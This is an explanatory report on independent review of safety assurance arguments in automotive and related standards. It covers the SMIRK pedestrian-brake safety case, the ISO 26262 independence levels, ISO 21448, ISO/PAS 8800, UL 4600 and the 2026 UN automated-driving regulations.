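# Independent review of safety assurance arguments in automotive and other safety-critical standards

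## What is a safety assurance argument, and what makes a review of it independent?

A safety assurance argument is a chain of reasoning that links evidence about a machine to the claim that the machine is acceptably safe. A safety case consists of this argument and the evidence it cites, for one stated system and one stated use. Developers of cars, trains, aircraft, weapons and nuclear plants write safety cases, usually because a law, a standard or a customer requires them to. An independent review is any examination of a safety case by people who did not produce it. The most obvious reason for one is that the people who write a safety case often work for the company that built the product and wants to sell it.

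### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case starts from one overall claim. Its authors split that claim into smaller and smaller ones until a test report, an analysis or an inspection record can support each one directly. The argument explains why the larger claim is true if the smaller ones are. Authors often leave it out. *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments* (Froome, 2005) found that many British safety cases contained only an implicit argument, so the reviewer had to work out what it was before judging it.

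Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, has the most detailed rules. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineers' association, publishes its current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A claim goes in a rectangle, an explanation of the reasoning step in a parallelogram, and a reference to evidence in a circle. Other symbols hold assumptions and context, such as the conditions in which the claim applies. Arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it, and they may never form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. The main alternative, claims-argument-evidence, uses fewer symbols for much the same tree.

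The diagram shows a reader clearly where to challenge the argument, but SCSC warns that using the notation does not make an argument true.

### An emergency brake that relies on a neural network

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the part of a pedestrian emergency brake whose behaviour is learned from training data. The system, SMIRK, runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle. The code, images and safety argument are all public.

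The brake uses radar to track objects ahead of the car. When a collision is less than four seconds away, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network trained to recognise pedestrians. If the network finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules checks that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the combined confidence exceeds a threshold, the car brakes at full power.

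The operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work, is deliberately narrow: a rural single-lane asphalt road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one upright pedestrian. Even so, the full argument draws on 34 items of evidence and documentation. Its top claim, supported by five sub-claims, is that within this domain the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements, so that the car brakes if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian.

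| Sub-claim | What its authors assert | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The detailed requirements on the component correctly express "brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent" | A hazard analysis workshop; a formal inspection of the requirements document |
| Data | The training and test images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | A log of how the simulator produced 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with plain shapes; statistical checks; an inspection of the data specification |
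| Performance | The trained network meets its numerical targets on images it never saw in training | Internal tests on 139,526 images, with 0.31% of pedestrians missed within 50 m (limit 7%); further tests on a separate verification set |
| Integration | The requirements still hold when the network runs inside the whole braking system | 38 simulated driving scenarios, repeated with random changes of up to 10% |
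| Monitoring | Unfamiliar objects do not set off the brakes | The anomaly detector, which cut false detections within 80 m from 0.42% to 0.012% of images (limit 0.1%) |

All five depend on the assumption that the earlier hazard analysis found the right hazards and assigned the right requirements to the component. That analysis found two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking.

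### ASIL and SIL

The standards require more evidence when a failure would be worse. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers give each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. They base it on three judgements: how severe the injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters (exposure), and whether the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm (controllability). Of the two braking hazards, Borg and colleagues rate ghost braking as somewhat less severe than a missed pedestrian, but it does not automatically get the lower level, because the driver can still brake for the pedestrian and has no chance of counteracting ghost braking. The ASIL also affects how independent the reviewer has to be.

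IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and the rail standards use safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Engineers assign a level to a safety function, such as an automatic shutdown, and a reviewer can challenge their choice. In a sample argument from SCSC, the main protection system gets SIL 4 and the backup SIL 2, and the accompanying text suggests that a reader could reasonably ask whether anyone has shown that those levels fit the hazards. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force, and a third is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft of the third edition's first part adds requirements on levels of independence, according to the catalogue entry in Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*.

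### Verification, review, audit and approval

People outside the field, and quite a few inside it, use these words interchangeably. They name different jobs.

In verification, the project's own engineers check that what they built matches what they specified. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) distinguishes this from validation, which checks that the system meets its operational goals, and says that practitioners mostly combine the two as "V&V". For the brake, verification means running the test images and comparing the share of missed pedestrians with the 7% limit.

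A reviewer of the argument starts from those results and judges whether they support the claim. In Britain, this is the job of an independent safety assessor (ISA), someone outside the design team who gives an opinion on the safety case. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) distinguishes this task from assessing how the company manages safety, develops the system or verifies it, though an ISA may assess those too.

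An audit of the process checks whether the team did what its procedures required, such as whether the inspection of the brake's data specification took place, whether someone resolved each issue it raised, and whether the verification images stayed out of training. A team can pass such an audit perfectly and still produce an unsafe product, which is why the National Research Council warned against examining only the process. Froome, who helped write the British defence standard that introduced the ISA in 1991, likewise argues that safety is a property of the equipment, not of the process that produced it. The drafters first called the ISA an "independent safety assessor". Late in the drafting, a steering committee changed "assessor" to "auditor", and Froome says people have been confused about the scope of the job ever since.

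Approval, or certification, is a decision by an authority with the power to refuse, which a reviewer usually lacks. According to Froome, the project leader in British defence projects could overrule the assessor and carried full responsibility for safety. Where a regulator exists, it receives the assessor's report as one input among others.

A reviewer also has to avoid writing any of the argument under review. Contractors ask assessors to rewrite passages that the assessors have just rejected, which Froome calls a classic problem. An assessor who does so can no longer judge the argument independently, having written part of it. The assessor can still explain what is wrong or point to published guidance.

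### What review adds to testing

The published braking case passes the internal tests in the table, but a reviewer would still have many questions, and more testing of the same kind would not answer most of them.

Borg and colleagues required their network to identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy, and it achieved 95.9%. They took the 93% figure from a worked example in AMLAS, the University of York's method for building safety cases about learned components, then confirmed it in a feasibility analysis and in tests of their own system. This is good evidence that the system can reach 93%. Whether 93% is safe enough is a question about the requirements sub-claim, and testing the system against that threshold cannot settle it.

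The monitoring sub-claim has a different kind of gap. The anomaly detector rejected every non-pedestrian object in the internal tests, but those objects were all plain spheres or cones. This is weak evidence that it would reject animals, which the developers name as a likely cause of ghost braking. They acknowledge this and list the poor validity of simulated negative examples among their main lessons.

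Within 80 m, the detector cut false detections from 444 to 13, but missed pedestrians rose from 173 to 193 because it sometimes rejected a real person as unfamiliar. Both totals are far inside the limits, so they are not a concern in themselves. A reviewer would still want the argument to acknowledge that the detector strengthens the case on ghost braking but slightly weakens it on missed pedestrians.

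Some findings are just slips. One requirement allows the network to miss a pedestrian in more than one image in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images. The results section compares the measured 0.24% with a limit of 3% instead. The system passes either way, and no test would have flagged the mismatch.

The largest question is where the claim applies. One step in the argument is that the test platform represents the platform on which the system will operate. For SMIRK, both are the same simulator, so this step holds almost by definition. The step would fail if the same safety case were used for a real car, even though no test result would have changed.

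Nobody can check every strand of a large case this closely. The ISA Working Group advises assessors to match their effort to the risk, both in how many strands of the argument they cover and in how far down they follow each one. It also warns that they must not take the risk figure from the safety case itself. A serious error in the case may make its risk estimate too low, and a light review based on that estimate would then miss the error.

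### Three kinds of independence

The usual vocabulary comes from IEEE 1012, a standard on verification and validation from the engineering association IEEE. In an annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) defines independence by three parameters: technical, managerial and financial. The National Research Council had already used the same three in 1993. IEEE (2025) has since issued a newer edition, and NASA's software handbook still lists the three parameters, with "cost" in place of "financial". The definitions concern teams that verify software, but they can be applied with little difficulty to people who review safety cases.

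Technical independence means the reviewers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own tools, or test any they share with the developers. Managerial independence means the reviewers belong to a separate organisation and choose what to examine, how and when. They report to the developers and programme management at the same time, without needing the developers' consent. Financial independence means someone outside the development organisation controls the reviewers' budget.

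A reviewer can have one kind of independence and lack another. Suppose the maker of the braking system brings in an engineer from its truck division who has never worked on the system. She is technically independent, but she has no managerial independence if she reports to the braking project's manager and he decides which sub-claims she looks at and reads her findings before anyone else does.

Now suppose the company hires an outside firm that answers to the board and chooses what to examine, but is paid from the project's budget. The project runs late, the manager diverts the money, and the review stops after the requirements and data sub-claims. The firm had technical and managerial independence but not financial independence. NASA had a similar arrangement. The National Research Council found that the safety and quality office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director,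 not to the Space Shuttle program, but got part of its funds for this work from the program.

Technical independence can also be missing, and this is harder to spot from an organisation chart. A reviewer might have a protected budget and a direct line to the board, but rerun the braking tests in the developers' own simulator. If the simulator renders pedestrians too cleanly, both sets of results will be wrong in the same way. IEEE allows teams to share a simulator when a separate one would cost too much, provided the reviewers first check that it does not hide errors. Borg and colleagues report from earlier work that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in different simulators.

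Independence comes in degrees. IEEE describes five common arrangements, from "classical", in which a separate organisation has all three kinds of independence in full, to "embedded", in which the checkers work beside the developers and have very little of any kind. Regulations and standards generally require the classical form where a software failure could kill people. The review in the braking case was much less independent. Engineers from the organisations that wrote the paper inspected the requirements and data documents, and the paper's peer reviewers provided the outside scrutiny.

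Froome's informal test of independence is that a searching assessment should help the assessor's career rather than harm it. An outside consultant who depends on the same manufacturer for next year's contract may fail that test, while an employee backed by a strong safety department may pass. The US Air Force described a drawback of separation to the National Research Council: the further a checking team is from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings take to reach them.

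## What does ISO 26262 require of the people who review a vehicle's safety case?

ISO 26262 requires people who did not write a carmaker's main safety documents to check them, but these reviewers can all be the carmaker's own employees. The standard adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles, and its second edition, from 2018, is still current. The rules on review are in clauses 6.4.9 to 6.4.12 of Part 2, which covers safety management.

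These checks are called confirmation measures. A confirmation review examines a single document, a functional safety audit examines how the team worked, and a functional safety assessment examines the product. According to ISO (2018), all three serve to judge the functional safety that the product has achieved, or a component's contribution to it. Functional safety here means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.

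*Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018), which compares ISO 26262 with a standard for aircraft electronics, notes that ISO 26262 requires independence only in the confirmation measures, not in ordinary testing. The engineers who built a pedestrian-braking system may therefore run all of its image tests themselves.

### Confirmation review

A confirmation reviewer checks one document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, against ISO 26262's requirements for it. According to 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a Chinese engineering explainer, clause 6.4.10.3 directs the reviewer to check that the document is correct, complete, consistent and adequate. The review can start once the document is finished and must end before series production begins.

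The reviewer then reports whether the document complies. If it does not, the authors revise it based on the findings. In *車載システム開発における機能安全規格ISO26262準拠性確認手法の果たす役割*, a 2023 white paper from the chip-design company Synopsys, Chonnad, Sargsyan and Litovtchenko add that a review of the safety case must also decide whether its argument is convincing. They allow the reviewer to use a company checklist, which makes it easier to confirm that an argument is present than to judge its quality.

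### Functional safety audit

An auditor compares the team's work with the process objectives in ISO 26262 and with the project's safety plan, which lists the safety activities and who will carry them out. The auditor also checks that the required documents exist. Companies may tailor the standard by leaving out or changing activities that do not fit their project, and the auditor reviews their reasons.

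The audit must finish before release for production. Chonnad and colleagues describe at least two rounds, one when the requirements and architecture are complete and another after design and verification. Auditors can catch a weak process in the early round, while there is still time to fix it. In this scheme, they classify each finding as a nonconformity or an opportunity for improvement, and the audit stays open until the team resolves every nonconformity.

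### Functional safety assessment

The assessor has the widest task, which is to judge whether the item (a complete vehicle-level function, such as automatic braking) achieves functional safety. The assessor considers the documents, the processes, and whether the safety measures are suitable and effective, and draws on the results of the confirmation reviews and the audit.

Planning for the assessment has to start no later than system-level development, according to 42HOW, and the assessor works alongside the project until release. At the end the assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. A conditional acceptance comes with a list of corrections. Chonnad and colleagues explain that after a rejection, the team corrects the problems and the assessor repeats the assessment. If the team changes the product afterwards, it has to repeat the affected measures or add new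 ones.

The company, not the assessor, decides whether to release the car for production. ISO describes this as a separate, formal decision that takes the results of the confirmation measures into account.

A note in clause 6.4.9.1 also permits companies to combine confirmation reviews and audits with the assessment, for instance when they handle similar variants of one item.

### Levels I0 to I3

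How independent the reviewer must be from the authors depends on the ASIL and on the document being reviewed. ISO 26262 has four levels of independence. ISO (2022) reprints the wording of I2 and I3 in a comparison of the car and motorcycle rules, and 42HOW gives all four.

| Level | Who carries out the measure |
|---|---|
| I0 | The measure is only a recommendation, but if the company performs it, someone other than the author must do so |
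| I1 | Someone other than the author must perform it |
| I2 | Someone independent of the team that created the document must perform it, meaning a person who does not report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | Someone independent of the department that created the document must perform it, with separate management, resources and release authority |

Release authority is the power to sign off a document as finished. So at I3, the head of the department that wrote the safety case cannot be the reviewer's boss, control the reviewer's resources or decide whether the review is finished.

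The next table gives the levels engineers commonly cite for the 2018 edition. A project should take its levels from the full text, which ISO sells.

| Measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the safety case | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety audit | none | I0 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | none | I0 | I2 | I3 |

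Accounts differ at ASIL B. Chonnad and colleagues describe the audit as mandatory there, whereas I0 makes it a recommendation.

The hazard analysis needs the most independent reviewer at every ASIL, because the analysis sets the ASIL and the ASIL determines how strict the other measures are. If a hazard that should be rated D were rated A, a colleague on the same team could review the safety case and the project could skip the assessment. For the same reason, the ISA Working Group warns against taking the risk figure from the safety case under review.

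I3 covers most of what IEEE 1012 calls managerial and financial independence, at least from one department. It does not require technical independence, because a reviewer at I3 may still rely on the developers' tools.

I3 also requires independence only from the authors' department, so the reviewer and the authors may have the same chief executive, share price and launch date. The motorcycle wording is especially clear on this. It allows the reviewer to come from "a different department or organization", provided the two sides do not report to the department leader who releases the document. A carmaker with a central safety department can therefore fill every role from its own staff, while a start-up with a single engineering department probably has to hire someone.

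### The pedestrian brake at ASIL D

Suppose a carmaker puts a braking system like SMIRK, the simulated one from the previous section, into a production car, and its hazard analysis rates the hazard of missing a pedestrian ASIL D. The project then needs nine confirmation reviews, an audit and an assessment before release. ISO lists most of the documents involved. The questions below are examples of what a reviewer could ask about each document, and the last column again follows the levels engineers commonly cite.

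| Measure | A question for the reviewer | Reviewer must come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the impact analysis | Is this a new brake, a modified one, or an old one in a new setting? | The department |
| Review of the hazard analysis | Does it include both missed pedestrians and ghost braking, with the right ratings? | The department |
| Review of the safety plan | Does the plan leave out any activity without a sound reason? | The department |
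| Review of the functional safety concept | Do the requirements on the radar, camera and brakes together meet the safety goals? | The department |
| Review of the technical safety concept | Does the proposed design meet those requirements, including when a sensor fails? | The department |
| Review of the integration and test strategy | Will the tests exercise the network inside the whole braking system? | The team |
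| Review of the safety validation specification | Will trials in the real car check what the hazard analysis assumed about drivers? | The team |
| Review of the safety analyses | Could one fault, such as a power failure, disable the radar and camera together? | The department |
| Review of the safety case | Does the evidence support the claim that the brake is acceptably safe? | The department |
| Functional safety audit | Did the team carry out the inspections in its plan and resolve the issues they raised? | The department |
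| Functional safety assessment | Does the finished brake achieve functional safety? | The department |

At ASIL D, an engineer on the team that produced the work could carry out none of the eleven confirmation measures. An engineer on another team in the braking department, with a different direct superior, could review only the test strategy and the validation specification. An engineer in the company's central safety department or at an outside firm could carry out all eleven, as long as that department or firm has its own management, resources and release authority.

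Most of the reviews require independence from more than the document's authors. For the hazard analysis, the safety plan, both safety concepts, the test documents and the safety analyses, the reviewer must also be independent of the item's developers and of project management. For the impact analysis, the reviewer must be independent of the author and of project management. A central safety engineer who had helped to design the anomaly detector would therefore be a poor choice to review the hazard analysis, even if she had not worked on that document.

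ISO relaxed this requirement for motorcycles, where the reviewer of a hazard analysis has to be independent only of the people who created it. ISO explains the changes to the confirmation measures as an adaptation to the scale of motorcycle development. This suits small companies, though the risk to a rider does not depend on the size of the manufacturer.

The carmaker cannot lower these levels by splitting a safety requirement between parts. ISO 26262 permits such a split, called ASIL decomposition, in which two sufficiently independent parts share the requirement and each takes a lower ASIL. The radar and the camera might each get ASIL B, for example. But the confirmation measures still keep the ASIL of the original safety goal, according to Code of China's *GB/T 34590.1-2022* (2022), a translation of the Chinese version of the standard's vocabulary.

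If one company makes the camera and another makes its processor, each can commission an assessment of its own part, but only the complete item can achieve functional safety. A supplier's assessment is therefore limited in scope and becomes an input to the next assessment up the supply chain. The carmaker appoints the people who make the overall judgement, and they may rely on reports about the camera and the processor written by each supplier's own safety department. Each report can satisfy I3 even if nobody outside the supply chain has reviewed any of the work.

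### How deep the review must go

The 2018 edition gives reviewers more direction than the 2011 first edition. ISO added a separate sub-clause on confirmation reviews and lists "objective oriented confirmation measures" among the main changes. The Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 34590.2-2022* (2022), the Chinese version of Part 2, also records new requirements on the scope and personnel of the assessment and on the audit report.

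Even so, the requirements leave a lot to the individual reviewer. 42HOW reads the confirmation review and the audit as compliance checks, which would leave only the assessor to judge whether the design's safety measures are reasonable. Chonnad and colleagues expect the safety case reviewer to use technical judgement too, since deciding whether an argument is convincing requires it. The word "adequate" in clause 6.4.10.3 could support either reading. A reviewer might call the brake's data specification adequate because it has every required heading, or inadequate because all the non-pedestrian objects in the tests were spheres and cones.

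Chonnad and colleagues state that assessors also decide how broadly and deeply to analyse the safety activities. This discretion protects a good assessor from a project manager who wants a quick signature, but it also means that either a short reading of the main documents or a detailed re-examination of the evidence can end in a valid assessment report. Part 2 includes an example agenda for assessing an ASIL D item, but the agenda is in an informative annex, which ISO does not allow anyone to treat as a requirement.

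Ward (2025), in *Evolution of Functional Safety*, a presentation from the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, reports "tick box" mentalities among users of ISO 26262, even though the standard specifies what to do and not necessarily how. This is an impression from practice, not a measurement, but one would expect it when reviewers can sign off after either a checklist or a thorough examination. China has tried to address this with a separate national standard on audit and assessment methods. Code of China's *Road vehicles* lists a part on hardware.

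A more basic limit is the scope of ISO 26262, which covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. ISO expressly excludes their nominal performance, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. Suppose the brake's neural network runs exactly as designed but fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair because its training images included no wheelchair users. Nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. A reviewer could complete all eleven measures without deciding whether 93% accuracy is enough. That question belongs mainly to ISO 21448, which covers hazards from insufficient performance, and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles.

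### Competence and outside bodies

ISO 26262 requires organisations to run a competence management system which ensures that people's competence matches their responsibilities. The Chinese version covers this subject in a single sub-clause. Chonnad and colleagues add that auditors need sufficient skills and qualifications, and the authority to do the job. The employer decides which skills and qualifications are sufficient.

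For the pedestrian brake, this matters at least as much as the reporting line. An engineer with twenty years of experience in hydraulic brakes might be excellent at reviewing the braking hardware but unable to judge whether the training data are balanced. The carmaker ought to notice this gap and add a second reviewer. If it does not, the person most likely to object is the auditor, whom the carmaker also chose.

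ISO 26262 also does not require an outside body. Chonnad and colleagues define independence throughout as independence within the organisation. The standard is voluntary, and much of the pressure to follow it comes from customers. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, notes that most contracts for automotive electronics suppliers explicitly require compliance, so non-compliance would breach the contract. ZVEI bases compliance on an accepted safety case and, at higher ASILs, an assessment. It also cautions that full compliance is generally the minimum for functional safety and may not be enough for product safety as a whole.

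A company can depart from a requirement of ISO 26262 and still comply if it has a rationale for why this is acceptable and someone has evaluated that rationale under the rules of Part 2. This flexibility is sensible, since no single set of rules fits both a window motor and an automatic brake. But it makes the quality of the in-house reviewer more important, because that reviewer may be the only person who questions the rationale.

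Some companies pay for an outside assessment even though ISO 26262 would accept the work of their internal team. Semiconductor Engineering's *Accelerating Automotive Safety Certification With ASIL Compliant Certified IP* describes how Synopsys prepares more than 80 safety documents for one family of processor designs. An internal safety team carries out the confirmation reviews, audits and assessments at the levels of independence in ISO 26262, and the material then goes to a third party. The outside assessment helps sell the design to customers who cannot inspect Synopsys themselves.

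### The third edition

ISO is revising the standard. *ISO/WD 26262-3*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, dates the start of work on Part 3 to October 2024 and lists the part's new title as "Product development at the item level" instead of "Concept phase".

The timetable is unsettled. Ward's slides gave late 2027 as the likely publication date. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), by the consultancy Omnex, gives a later date, the second quarter of 2028, and forecasts the Draft International Standard, the version on which national bodies vote, for late 2027. At least one part is well ahead of that, as ISO registered Part 8, on supporting processes, at the Draft International Standard stage on 14 October 2026. Part 1, the vocabulary, was still a second working draft in March.

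There is no public sign yet of a change to the confirmation measures. They belong to Part 2, and the project entries for Parts 1, 3 and 8 do not mention them. Omnex lists five gaps for the committees to address, starting with the validation of machine learning, including training data and drift in neural networks, but it does not list the independence or competence of reviewers. If the new edition covers learned components more fully, confirmation reviewers will have to judge material that many of them have never worked with. A competence rule as brief as the present one would leave each employer to decide whether they are qualified to do so.

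## What do the newer rules for automated driving and vehicle AI require?

ISO 26262 does not address whether a vehicle that works exactly as designed is safe enough, and it lets a carmaker's own staff do all the reviewing. Newer industry standards address that question, but the company still chooses who reviews its work. Under newer government rules on automated driving, a public authority examines, or will soon examine, the manufacturer's safety argument in Europe, Japan and other places where a vehicle needs approval before sale.

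### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). A typical case is an automatic braking system that fails to brake for a wheelchair user even though nothing in it has broken.

Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They reduce known hazards by improving the system or narrowing the conditions in which it operates. Unknown hazards are more difficult because developers can only search for them, for example through long test drives or randomised simulation, and then argue that the search was thorough enough.

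Before release, the developers must justify their acceptance criteria and show that the remaining risk meets them. For the pedestrian brake, they would have to explain why 93% accuracy is enough. The evaluation ends in a recommendation to accept, conditionally accept or reject the release, as in a functional safety assessment.

ISO 21448 does not use ASILs, so it has no counterpart to ISO 26262's levels I0 to I3, which set how independent the reviewer must be based on the risk. The company sets the acceptance criteria, gathers the evidence and picks the person who decides whether the evidence is good enough. A carmaker can give this job to its functional safety assessor, but that person would need to understand statistics and camera perception as well as hardware faults.

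### ISO/PAS 8800: evaluating an argument about AI

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI in series-production road vehicles and focuses on machine learning. It covers both malfunctions and "output insufficiencies", such as when a network running as designed misses a pedestrian. The document is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

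Clause 8 covers the assurance argument's context, the categories of evidence, and the role of numerical targets alongside qualitative reasoning. Clause 8.7, on evaluating the argument, takes up about one page of the 172-page document, compared with about sixteen for data. A reviewer therefore probably gets more help with checking the brake's training images than with deciding whether the whole argument is sound, though page counts are a crude measure. ISO also chose not to cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

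Clause 14.5 covers the "continual, periodic re-evaluation" of the argument once vehicles are on the road. This could change the reviewer's job considerably. If cars with the pedestrian brake start stopping for deer, the evidence that the anomaly detector rejects animals looks much weaker, even though the team has no design change to send back for review. A company that re-evaluates its argument regularly should notice this. The next clauses cover field data collection, the evaluation of risk in the field, and retraining, which leads to re-validation and re-approval.

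A UN working paper on automotive AI is stricter about retraining. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the paper treats a retrained model as a new version of the system, which needs verification, validation and assessment again.

ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, so a company that applies both still needs ISO 26262's confirmation measures, with their levels of independence. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, gives broader guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems. It is voluntary, like the others, and gives no outside body a right to see the safety case.

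### UL 4600: who judges the substance?

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets criteria for the safety case as a whole. Developers can use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 underneath it.

UL 4600 divides the review between the development team and an independent assessor, according to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors. Experts within the development team judge the technical substance in a self-assessment. The independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, meaning that a reader can follow each claim to its evidence.

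Suppose a company puts the brake's pedestrian detector into a driverless shuttle. The independent assessor would check that the safety case covers animals on the road and that the relevant claim cites a test report. The development team would answer the technical question of how well results from tests on plain spheres and cones apply to deer.

This is practical because the team knows the system best and an outsider might need months to catch up. But it leaves the hardest judgements to the people with the most to lose from an unfavourable answer. A diligent auditor could confirm that every claim about the shuttle has supporting evidence without ever having to judge the quality of that evidence.

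The independent assessor can be an employee of the developer. The developer does not have to show the technical content of the safety case to the public or to any third party. The assessment report states how far the company conforms to the standard without describing that content, so a reader would learn almost nothing about why the shuttle's safety case had passed.

The guide dates from September 2021, when the first edition was current. The second edition, from March 2022, revised the requirements on external versus independent assessment and on self-audit versus self-assessment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*. A third edition followed in 2023. A company should take each assessor's exact duties from the current text, because the revisions affected how these duties are divided.

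### The two UN instruments of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for international vehicle rules, adopted two instruments on automated driving. The UN News article *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China.

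Both instruments cover systems that do all of the driving within a stated operational design domain. These range from Level 3, where a person must take over when the system requests it, to Level 5, where nobody ever has to. They would cover the driverless shuttle, but not emergency braking on its own, because a human is still driving.

The manufacturer must use a safety case and a safety management system to show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The safety management system is how the company organises its safety work throughout the vehicle's life. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. How strictly reviewers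 assess the manufacturer's documents therefore limits how strict the rules can be.

#### Auditing the safety management system

An auditor of the safety management system, like a functional safety auditor, examines how the company works, not the vehicle. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft GTR, lists periodic independent audits, both internal and external, among the manufacturer's duties.

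Under the type-approvalRegulation, a public authority also checks the system. Proposed guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, directs the approval authority or its technical service (an organisation it designates to do its testing and inspection) to verify the company's safety policy. The policy would have to cover, among other things, safety governance, evidence of commitment to safety and ways to engage staff in a safety culture.

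#### Assessing the safety case

Under the Regulation, the type-approval authority reviews the safety case. Under the GTR, a designated assessor may review it, depending on the country, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The assessor can also test the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs reports that guidance the European Commission proposed in April 2026 lets the assessor base these confirmatory tests on the claims in the safety case. The tests may take place inside the operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it. An assessor who doubted the evidence from tests with spheres and cones could put a model deer in front of the shuttle to see how it responded.

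The proposed guidance also allows virtual tests, which could bring back the problem of a shared simulator misleading both the developers and the assessor. To prevent this, the rules require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible. For physical testing, another Commission proposal mentions ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for competent and impartial laboratories, but does not require manufacturers or outside test organisations to be accredited under it.

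The human-driver benchmark leaves even more to the reviewer's judgement. Sidley notes that the GTR sets no quantitative performance requirements. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers explain how they define a competent and careful driver, and no approach takes priority over the others.

Carmakers and consumer advocates disagree about outside review, but both want a more measurable benchmark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objects that the rules define no baseline for the comparison with a human driver. The nonprofit Consumer Reports (2026) calls the comparison insufficient without objective evaluation criteria. For now, a reviewer has to judge both how well the shuttle drives and whether the company chose a fair human driver for the comparison.

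#### Approval in one country, sale in many

The two instruments differ most in their legal effect. Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that a vehicle approved in one of these countries can be sold in another without further approval. If the Dutch authority approved the shuttle, for example, Japan would normally accept the decision. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but a mistake by one authority could affect many countries.

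That authority's competence is therefore very important, and the Regulation sets requirements for it. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether these requirements would also apply to authorities that only receive another country's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British representative replied that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval. A receiving country may therefore have nobody who could recognise a poor review.

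GTR No. 26 has no direct legal effect on manufacturers. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that each member country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of a GTR into its own rules. A country that cannot do so tells the UN why. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so new domestic rules would have to specify who assesses a safety case and whether the assessment comes before sale.

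Neither instrument binds manufacturers yet. UN News expected the framework to enter into force within about a month. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of the Regulation's text on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027.

The guidance for manufacturers and reviewers is also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists it for possible adoption in March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts also plan to revisit the safety case requirements and propose amendments by the end of October 2027. The first authorities to assess a safety case under the Regulation may have to do so before the guidance is final.

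### The European Union, China and Britain

The EU acted before the UN with Regulation 2022/1426, which has governed the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to its fifth recital, on EUR-Lex, performance requirements and tests are not enough for such complex systems, so the manufacturer must also supply documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to passengers and other road users.

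The approval authority or its technical service audits the safety management system and assesses the safety concept, the manufacturer's explanation of how the design keeps the vehicle safe. It also examines simulation tools and tests the vehicle. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has written guidance on the requirements, including the annex on compliance assessment. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to also incorporate the UN Regulation into its type-approval framework.

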